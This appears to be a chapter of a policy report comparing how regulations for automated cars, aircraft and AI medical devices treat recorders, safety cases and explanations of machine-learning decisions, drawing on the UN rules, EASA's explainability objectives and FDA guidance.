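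The draft's performance requirements are general. The car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and the car must detect and respond to relevant objects, but the draft sets no maximum miss rate. The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes this as a general concept and states that manufacturers are expected to explain how they determine and apply it. One company could compare its cars with the average driver on the same streets and another with a sober, attentive driver, which would be a much harder target.

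### What the car has to record

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, uses a hypothetical crash to ask what an automated car should record. In ITU (2021), an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Only the car can supply a record of what it detected and did.

The recorder in the UN rules is called a data storage system for automated driving. Sidley reports that the data must be protected against manipulation and retrievable in standard formats, and that the manufacturer must explain how to interpret them. Recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs list two kinds of data. The first is time-stamped events, such as the system switching on, leaving its ODD or starting an emergency fallback. The second is a continuous record around events such as collisions, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data.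 Under an amendment of May 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), camera images run from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after.

Seven seconds would have been long enough in Tempe, where the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the images would only have shown her crossing the road. Investigators found the fault because Uber's software had also logged how it classified her and where it expected her to go. The summary of the recommendations mentions neither kind of data. An end-to-end model may not produce such data, and investigators could not replay the crash on it from the images alone.

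### Explaining a model's decisions

None of the duties Sidley lists requires a manufacturer to explain why a learned component made a particular decision. A manufacturer could include a heat map or a causal analysis in its safety case, and the authority would judge how much it adds. The manufacturer could equally rely on test results.

The drafters did consider AI. In December 2025, two industry associations, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for their suppliers, submitted a paper to clarify the draft's statement on the use of AI (listed in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2025). France had raised the subject at a UN meeting in 2022, where its expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the importance of being able to check that such systems work (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

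In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems, which is the strongest sign that the new rules leave a gap. Japan was concerned that people have limited insight into these systems' decisions, that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. It suggested first identifying the problems, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules.

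A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles generally. Its draft catalogue of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists 23 risks, including "blackbox behaviour", poor test coverage and training data that differ from conditions on the road. For each, it refers to standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 that might help manage the risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, which is meant for reference and would not impose new duties.

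Governments also have to decide how to treat a retrained model. A document on AI in vehicle safety, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, classifies a retrained model as a new version that needs new validation and assessment, and rules out models that keep learning on the road. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, from data collection to monitoring, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. But a well-run company can still release a model that handles cyclists worse than the last one, so auditing its procedures cannot replace comparing the two models.

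The UN rules provide for more information to users, though it is simple. The draft requires the car to indicate immediately whether an attempt to switch on automated driving has succeeded. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council also want the car to use a light together with a sound or vibration when it hands control back. If the car cancels the handover, it would have to tell the user promptly and give the reason, for example that the user was not ready to drive. The car can report such a reason correctly because it comes from a written rule, so fidelity is much less of a problem than it is for explanations of a neural network.

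### What the EU AI Act requires

Two often-cited provisions of the EU's 2024 AI Act concern explanation. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, robustness, known limitations and, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. Under Article 86, if an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person has the right to ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

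Neither article applies directly to an automated car's driving. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws, with those for cars and aircraft in Section B. Under Article 2, almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in Section B products. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle and aviation laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 13, so a version of it could reach carmakers through the rules for approving vehicles. They don't include Article 86, which applies only to uses listed in another annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not to that annex's entry covering safety components for managing road traffic.

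This split is reasonable because cars and aircraft already have authorities that approve them, and a second set of requirements could conflict with the first. But as a result, the EU AI Act has so far had little effect on how carmakers document pedestrian detectors. Aviation is further along, as its regulator is already drafting AI rules of this kind.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The timing of new vehicle rules depends on when the Commission acts, not on these dates, because vehicles are Section B products.

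### A person's right and an engineer's need

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as too risky. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might suffice, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed for such cases.

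If a robotaxi company automatically closed a passenger's account because of something its cabin camera recorded, it would probably owe the passenger such an explanation. It is much less clear that the GDPR covers a car's failure to brake for a pedestrian. The camera may have recorded personal data, but the car was controlling its own movement, not assessing the pedestrian as a lender assesses an applicant.

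Even if the right did apply, it would not produce the evidence that engineers need. A person using the right wants to understand one past decision well enough to challenge it, whereas an engineer wants to know what the detector will do in thousands of untested scenes. The explanation "The car would have braked if you had been wearing a light coat" might satisfy an injured man and could help his lawyer. But it gives the engineer only one data point, which does not show how many other people in dark coats the detector misses or whether the rain contributed. The engineer might instead need a table of miss rates by clothing and weather, from which the man would learn little about why the car hit him.

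### How the main jurisdictions compare

| Jurisdiction | Who judges safety before use | What companies record or report | Closest duty to explaining a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Approval authority or its technical service | Data from vehicles in use | Documents on the system's design and safety concept |
| United Kingdom | Government, which authorises each self-driving vehicle | Safety information that the regulator requires | Cooperating with incident inspectors |
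| United States | The manufacturer itself, at federal level | Certain crashes | Describing a defect in a recall report |
| China | Government authorities | Data from an on-board recorder | Providing the recorded data |

The EU had its own rules before the UN vote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in 2026, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers most of the same topics as the UN texts: a safety management system, traffic scenarios, criteria for assessing the safety concept and the simulations, and reports on data from vehicles in use. An early draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), also asked manufacturers to outline the software's architecture and show how they had arrived at the system's logic. This is easy for a hand-written braking rule, but a company could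 fully describe how it trained an end-to-end network without revealing what logic the network uses.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes it an offence to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold information the regulator requires. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Their role resembles that of the NTSB in Tempe, and could lead companies to keep better logs, because inspectors will ask for them. The UK planned its first trials of automated passenger services for late 2026. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects the UK to be among the first countries to put the UN rules into practice.

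The United States has no comparable federal approval. By law, its vehicle safety standards must be specific and objective, so a requirement to show "no unreasonable risk" fits poorly among them, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as a regulation. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and has streamlined the reports to focus on safety-critical information. It is also taking comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, data recording and remote assistance. The most detailed public accounts of software decisions come from recalls, where a company has to describe the defect. In Waymo's reports, these descriptions range from a clear mechanism to two different faults joined by "and/or".

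China has gone furthest in making the recorder compulsory. The national standard that requires it, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. China is also preparing a broader regulation on automated driving. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that the regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

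### Judging the outcome or requiring an explanation

Regulators could have required manufacturers to explain their models' decisions. The main argument against such a rule is that today's explanations are too unreliable to serve as a legal test. A manufacturer could comply with a heat map that hardly depends on what the model has learned, or with plausible sentences that have little influence on the car's path. Even a law that required explanations to be highly faithful to the model would have to choose between conflicting measures of fidelity.

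A rule that specifies outcomes also lets engineers choose the design. They can combine an opaque detector with a simple emergency brake, or build a modular system whose intermediate outputs people can read, and argue that the result is safe. AAMVA (2026), which represents American vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones for the UN rules. A rule requiring every component to be interpretable would probably exclude end-to-end systems, and nobody has shown that excluding them would save lives.

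The drawback of this freedom is that safety depends more on the assessor. In a conventional braking test, the official measures the stopping distance and compares it with a limit. With a safety case, the official has to judge whether hundreds of pages of argument are sound, usually while knowing far less about the system than the company that wrote them.

An invented example shows how easily an assessor can miss a problem. Suppose a safety case contains 200 claims, five of which rest on faulty evidence, and the assessor has time to check 20 at random in depth. The chance of picking none of the five is

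(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 59%

A good assessor would start with the most important claims, which would help if the faults were among them. But deciding which claims matter most takes expertise that regulators may lack. To find the fault in a claim such as "the detector responds to pedestrians and not to the car ahead", the assessor also has to know how to test it.

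The wording of the rules makes this harder, because "unreasonable risk" leaves much room for disagreement, and two national authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, point out that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to communicate about automated vehicles. In September 2026, the UK reported that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement.

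In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council objected to relying too much on paperwork. It said an audit is not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic rules, and asked for tests on that country's roads. Such tests would catch a car that ignores a local sign, but not a rare failure to detect pedestrians, because a few days of test drives include too few dangerous encounters.

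Monitoring in use could make up for some of an assessor's mistakes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with research that used American driving data, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure based on time to collision scored 0.832. Authorities could use such measures to notice a dangerous fleet before many people are hurt. But the data come from human drivers, and their crashes may have different warning signs from those of an automated car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

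Regulators could also help assessors without prescribing an explanation method. They could require manufacturers to keep every released version of a model and enough recorded input to rerun it, and to let an authority change the scene and observe the result. An assessor who doubts that a vehicle responds to pedestrians could then remove the car ahead from the recording and see whether the vehicle's behavior changes. This would address two of Japan's concerns about end-to-end systems, reproducibility and the search for root causes, and it would work for any design. Storing the data would be expensive, and the assessor would still need to know which changes to try.

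The UN has begun to address the differences between assessors. A workshop for countries to compare how they apply the rules met for the first time in October 2026, and the official guidance should be ready for adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this guidance adds no new requirements. A second group has until January 2029 to deliver drafts of new requirements. If Regulation No. 185 takes effect on schedule, authorities may have to assess end-to-end cars for two years or more before any rules specific to those cars exist.

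## Rules for aviation and medical devices

The UN rules for cars let a manufacturer argue that a car is safe without explaining individual decisions by a learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has drafted objectives for providing such explanations to engineers and pilots. Medical regulators mostly ask manufacturers to describe the device and show how well it works.

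### Who is in charge of the aircraft

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. The need for explanations during operation depends on the level. These levels are not the same as the SAE levels for cars.

| Level | Division of work | Example | Explanation needed in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI adds information | Better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
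| 1B | AI helps a person choose | Assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to support the person's decision |
| 2A | AI carries out assigned tasks under full oversight | Help with configuring the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the AI decided and did |
| 2B | AI and person share a goal and can reassign tasks | Virtual co-pilot in a single-pilot aircraft | Enough to discuss and agree on a plan |
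| 3A | AI acts, and a person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | AI acts alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA expects engineers, certifiers and investigators to need explanations at every level, including Level 3B, where there is no pilot to receive them.

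### Explanations for engineers and for crew

EASA separates engineers and investigators from pilots and air traffic controllers because the two groups need different explanations. Engineers and investigators want to know how inputs lead to outputs, where the model stops working and whether it is biased. Pilots and controllers want to anticipate what the system will do and judge whether it is right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) divides the first group further, distinguishing explanations for developers, for users, and for governance and maintenance.

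The concept paper has 19 explainability objectives, nine for engineers and investigators and ten for users. Under objective EXP-03, the applicant should document the methods that meet the engineers' needs. For image networks, EASA mentions heat maps, pictures of what each filter responds to, and simpler approximations of the model. It offers these only as examples and expects research to produce better methods.

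Under objective EXP-09, the recorder should start no later than the AI system and run for as long as the system does. Investigators should then be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, spot unexpected behaviour, and see when communication between crew and system broke down. An airborne system needs memory that survives a crash. The recording would cover more than the seven seconds of camera images on either side of an event in the UN rules for cars, and would give investigators the inputs they need to rerun the model. But EASA's wording covers the inputs and outputs of the whole system, which need not include intermediate outputs like those used to solve the Tempe case.

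Under EXP-12, explanations should help users judge whether a decision is appropriate. Suppose an assistant recommends diverting to a distant airport although another is closer. EASA suggests that the explanation could include the goal, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the source of the data. If the crew learn that the assistant ruled out the closer airport because of a thunderstorm in a 40-minute-old forecast, they can ask for a newer one.

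EXP-15 covers the timing of explanations. If an AI system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn about the system in training, which it calls "latent explainability". Training gives aviation an advantage over cars, because car buyers may never have read the manual.

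Two of the objectives for users are weaker. EXP-13 lets designers adapt the amount of detail to how much users trust the system, on the grounds that trusting users may accept less. But users who trust a system too much have the greatest need for information that might contradict it. Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid, which is the closest EASA comes to requiring fidelity. This objective is one sentence long, and EASA gives no advice on how to meet it, though it gives a page or more for each of the objectives on relevance, detail and timing. A manufacturer would have to choose its own fidelity test, and different tests can give contradictory results.

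Seven of the 19 objectives cover the system's confidence in its output, monitors that check whether the system is still within its operational design domain (ODD), and what the crew should do when a monitor raises an alarm. None of the seven requires an explanation of a decision. Engineers can test them with the measures of calibration and unfamiliarity described earlier, so they may be the easiest part of EASA's explainability section to enforce.

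### Keeping learned components away from the worst failures

Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, with level A for the worst. The scale for cars runs the other way, with D the strictest. EASA will initially accept components trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and those trained without labels only at level D. It cites a lack of operating experience and of agreed ways to meet the harder objectives.

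Kalra and Paddock's calculation for road deaths suggests another reason. For each customary failure limit for large aircraft, the table gives the number of hours without a failure that would demonstrate the limit with 95% confidence, which is ln(20) divided by the limit. The last column assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Level | Severity of failure | Limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time needed |
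|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |

The comparison is rough, because these limits apply to whole systems and certifiers do not assign a failure rate to software. Still, it shows that an airline could collect meaningful evidence at level C but not at level A, where engineers have to rely on understanding the design.

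Mathematical proof can sometimes replace flight hours. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can certify a network over all its possible inputs, and describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to verify ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks have five inputs each, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Proof is harder for a network that detects runways in camera images, because it has hundreds of thousands of inputs and a runway is as hard to specify as a pedestrian.

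EASA also puts evidence of performance before explanation. It calls explainability "impractical" without confidence that the model does its job, and admits that its assurance process may leave the inner design of a neural network unclear. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable for aircraft if people cannot understand or trace their processing. Taken literally, that would exclude most deep networks even from minor tasks, whereas EASA would allow them where a failure does limited harm.

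### What EASA has proposed and what is in force

Issue 02 is guidance that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed. It can still affect a manufacturer, because EASA may refer to it when certifying a particular product. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

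On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first formal step towards rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02 and responds to the EU AI Act, which applies to aviation through aviation law. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes the aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

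The proposal keeps the main ideas of the concept paper. EASA told Halldale that explanations for operators are a key element, because operators must understand a system's limits and step in when needed. The proposal also keeps an initial cap on criticality and rules out learning during operation. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show part of an ethics objective on interaction with AI moving to the explainability section.

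The proposal has not become law. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general framework to pilots, aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026 but had not done so as of September.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for automated analysis that has no direct user and no link to a decision. It wrote that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context". This is sensible, but it leaves a lot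 of room for manufacturers and certifiers to disagree about how much explanation a system needs.

### The industry standard and the American position

A committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing a more detailed engineering standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled data and stop learning before deployment. For aircraft, it applies only up to level C, the same limit EASA sets.

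The draft standard treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at set thresholds and which errors are acceptable. Its first issue leaves out human factors, including most of what EASA asks for in explanations to crew, although a subgroup has begun work on them. A manufacturer that followed the standard perfectly could therefore still have much of EASA's second group of objectives left to meet.

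In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page had earlier listed the end of 2026 as its target. It is unclear whether the committee met the June date, so the standard is best treated as a late draft.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Its principles include introducing AI in small steps, relying on industry standards, and treating a model that has finished learning differently from one that continues to learn in service. The roadmap does not bind manufacturers and has no counterpart to EASA's list of explainability objectives. The two agencies work together. The FAA belonged to the group that helped develop the European proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is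 Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

### What the FDA means by transparency

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved opaque medical devices based on their test results. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The main evidence was a study of 900 patients at ten clinics. The device detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for about 90% of the others. A trial of that size is feasible because the disease is common and the diagnosis can be checked, but neither is true of catastrophic failures in flight.

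In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. They define transparency as how well appropriate information reaches the relevant audiences, including information about the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic", meaning how it reached a result. The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic nobody can explain. The agencies treat explainability as one aspect of transparency and also discuss who needs information, when in their work they need it and in what form.

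A more specific FDA draft guidance, published in January 2025, covers AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to develop it, its performance in different groups of patients and its known limitations. It includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of this information. Neither document is legally binding or requires manufacturers to explain individual outputs.

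US law comes closest to requiring an explanation in an exemption from FDA regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. An explanation can therefore help a company avoid FDA review altogether, even though the explanation may be only a justification.

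In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act applies directly to high-risk medical devices (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so their manufacturers will have to meet its transparency requirements from August 2028.

### A proposal for the British health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, but neither defines what form evidence of interpretability should take for AI. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five checkpoints, so that safety officers need no new paperwork.

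| Checkpoint | Document | What explanations add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Hazard log | Which inputs the model relies on overall, for example from SHAP |
| Validation and verification | Risk management file | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical expectations |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
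| Risk control | Clinical safety case | A summary that links these findings to the safety argument |
| Monitoring after release | Surveillance plan and reports | Changes over time in what the model relies on |

The last checkpoint is the most original. Suppose a hospital approved a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when the model relied mainly on temperature and blood pressure. After the hospital changes its routine, the model's attributions shift towards whether a nurse has ordered a certain blood test. Its accuracy could stay high, because nurses order the test for patients they already suspect of having sepsis, but the warning would come too late to be of much use. A log of attributions might show this problem before the accuracy figures did.

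The second checkpoint is riskier because comparing explanations with what clinicians expect can favor explanations that are plausible but false. The table of evidence includes counterfactual checks but no fidelity test such as scrambling the model's weights.

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, developed the framework from regulations and published literature and illustrated it with a simulated sepsis system. The NHS standards do not require anyone to follow the framework, and it has not been tested in a hospital. The ventilator study by Jia and colleagues used real patients' records, but it did not test its safety argument in clinical use either.

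### Whether an explanation can justify one patient's treatment

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explainability methods cannot justify individual clinical decisions. They described a heat map that highlights part of a lung in an X-ray taken for suspected pneumonia. The highlighted area contains both useful and useless information, and the map does not show whether the model responded to fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart or a quirk of the X-ray machine. Doctors assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for themselves, so the map makes them more confident without good reason.

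Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation on varied patients instead. They still thought that developers and auditors could use explanations to find faults and study a model's overall behaviour. This distinction is close to EASA's division between audiences. The objection hardly applies to explanations for engineers, but it is a serious problem for those that a pilot or doctor is supposed to use to judge a single output.

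One reply is that the argument applies mainly to post-hoc methods, not to designs like DeepMind's eye-scan system, where the tissue map is part of the calculation. Another is that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, since a cancer specialist may have days to make a decision but an emergency dispatcher has only seconds to act on an alert. In *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), Amann and colleagues examined a system that detects cardiac arrest from emergency calls. They concluded that the need for explanation depends on factors such as how well developers have validated the system, its role in the decision and who uses it.

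Later evidence mostly supports Ghassemi and colleagues. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Some clinicians saw only an AI model's prediction, and others also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray. The researchers made some of the models systematically wrong. One, for instance, predicted pneumonia too readily in older patients.

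| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The clinicians were also completing an online survey without a real patient. Even so, this was a favourable test for explanations, because the biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as bone, which gave attentive clinicians a chance to notice that something was wrong. Heat maps that wrongly highlighted the lungs would not have given them that chance.

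### Audience, timing and legal force

| Document | Main audience | When the information arrives | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Engineers, certifiers, investigators and crew | In development, in flight and after an incident | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Developers, operators and authorities | Throughout the system's life | Proposal |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Developers and certifiers | In development | Late draft of a voluntary standard |
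| FAA roadmap | Industry and FAA staff | No set time | Plan |
| FDA, Canadian and UK principles | Clinicians, patients and others | When each audience needs it | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Organisations that use the device | With the instructions for use | Binding from August 2028 |
| Gigiu's framework | Safety officers and clinicians | From development to monitoring | One researcher's proposal |

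Aviation has the most detailed demands for explanation but few learned components in service. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any system at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Medical regulators, by contrast, have authorised many devices and make only general requests for information. The sectors differ partly because medical outcomes are easier to measure. A hospital can compare a diagnosis with a later test result, so a regulator can accept an opaque model that has done well in a trial, whereas air crashes are too rare to be a practical measure of a flight system's safety.

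The sectors also treat changes differently. EASA would require an applicant to return to the engineers' explanation methods even when it moves an unchanged model to another airport, because conditions there may differ. The FDA lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a model in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those versions without a new application. The arrangement generally doesn't require the manufacturer to check whether the retrained model still produces its answers in the same way.
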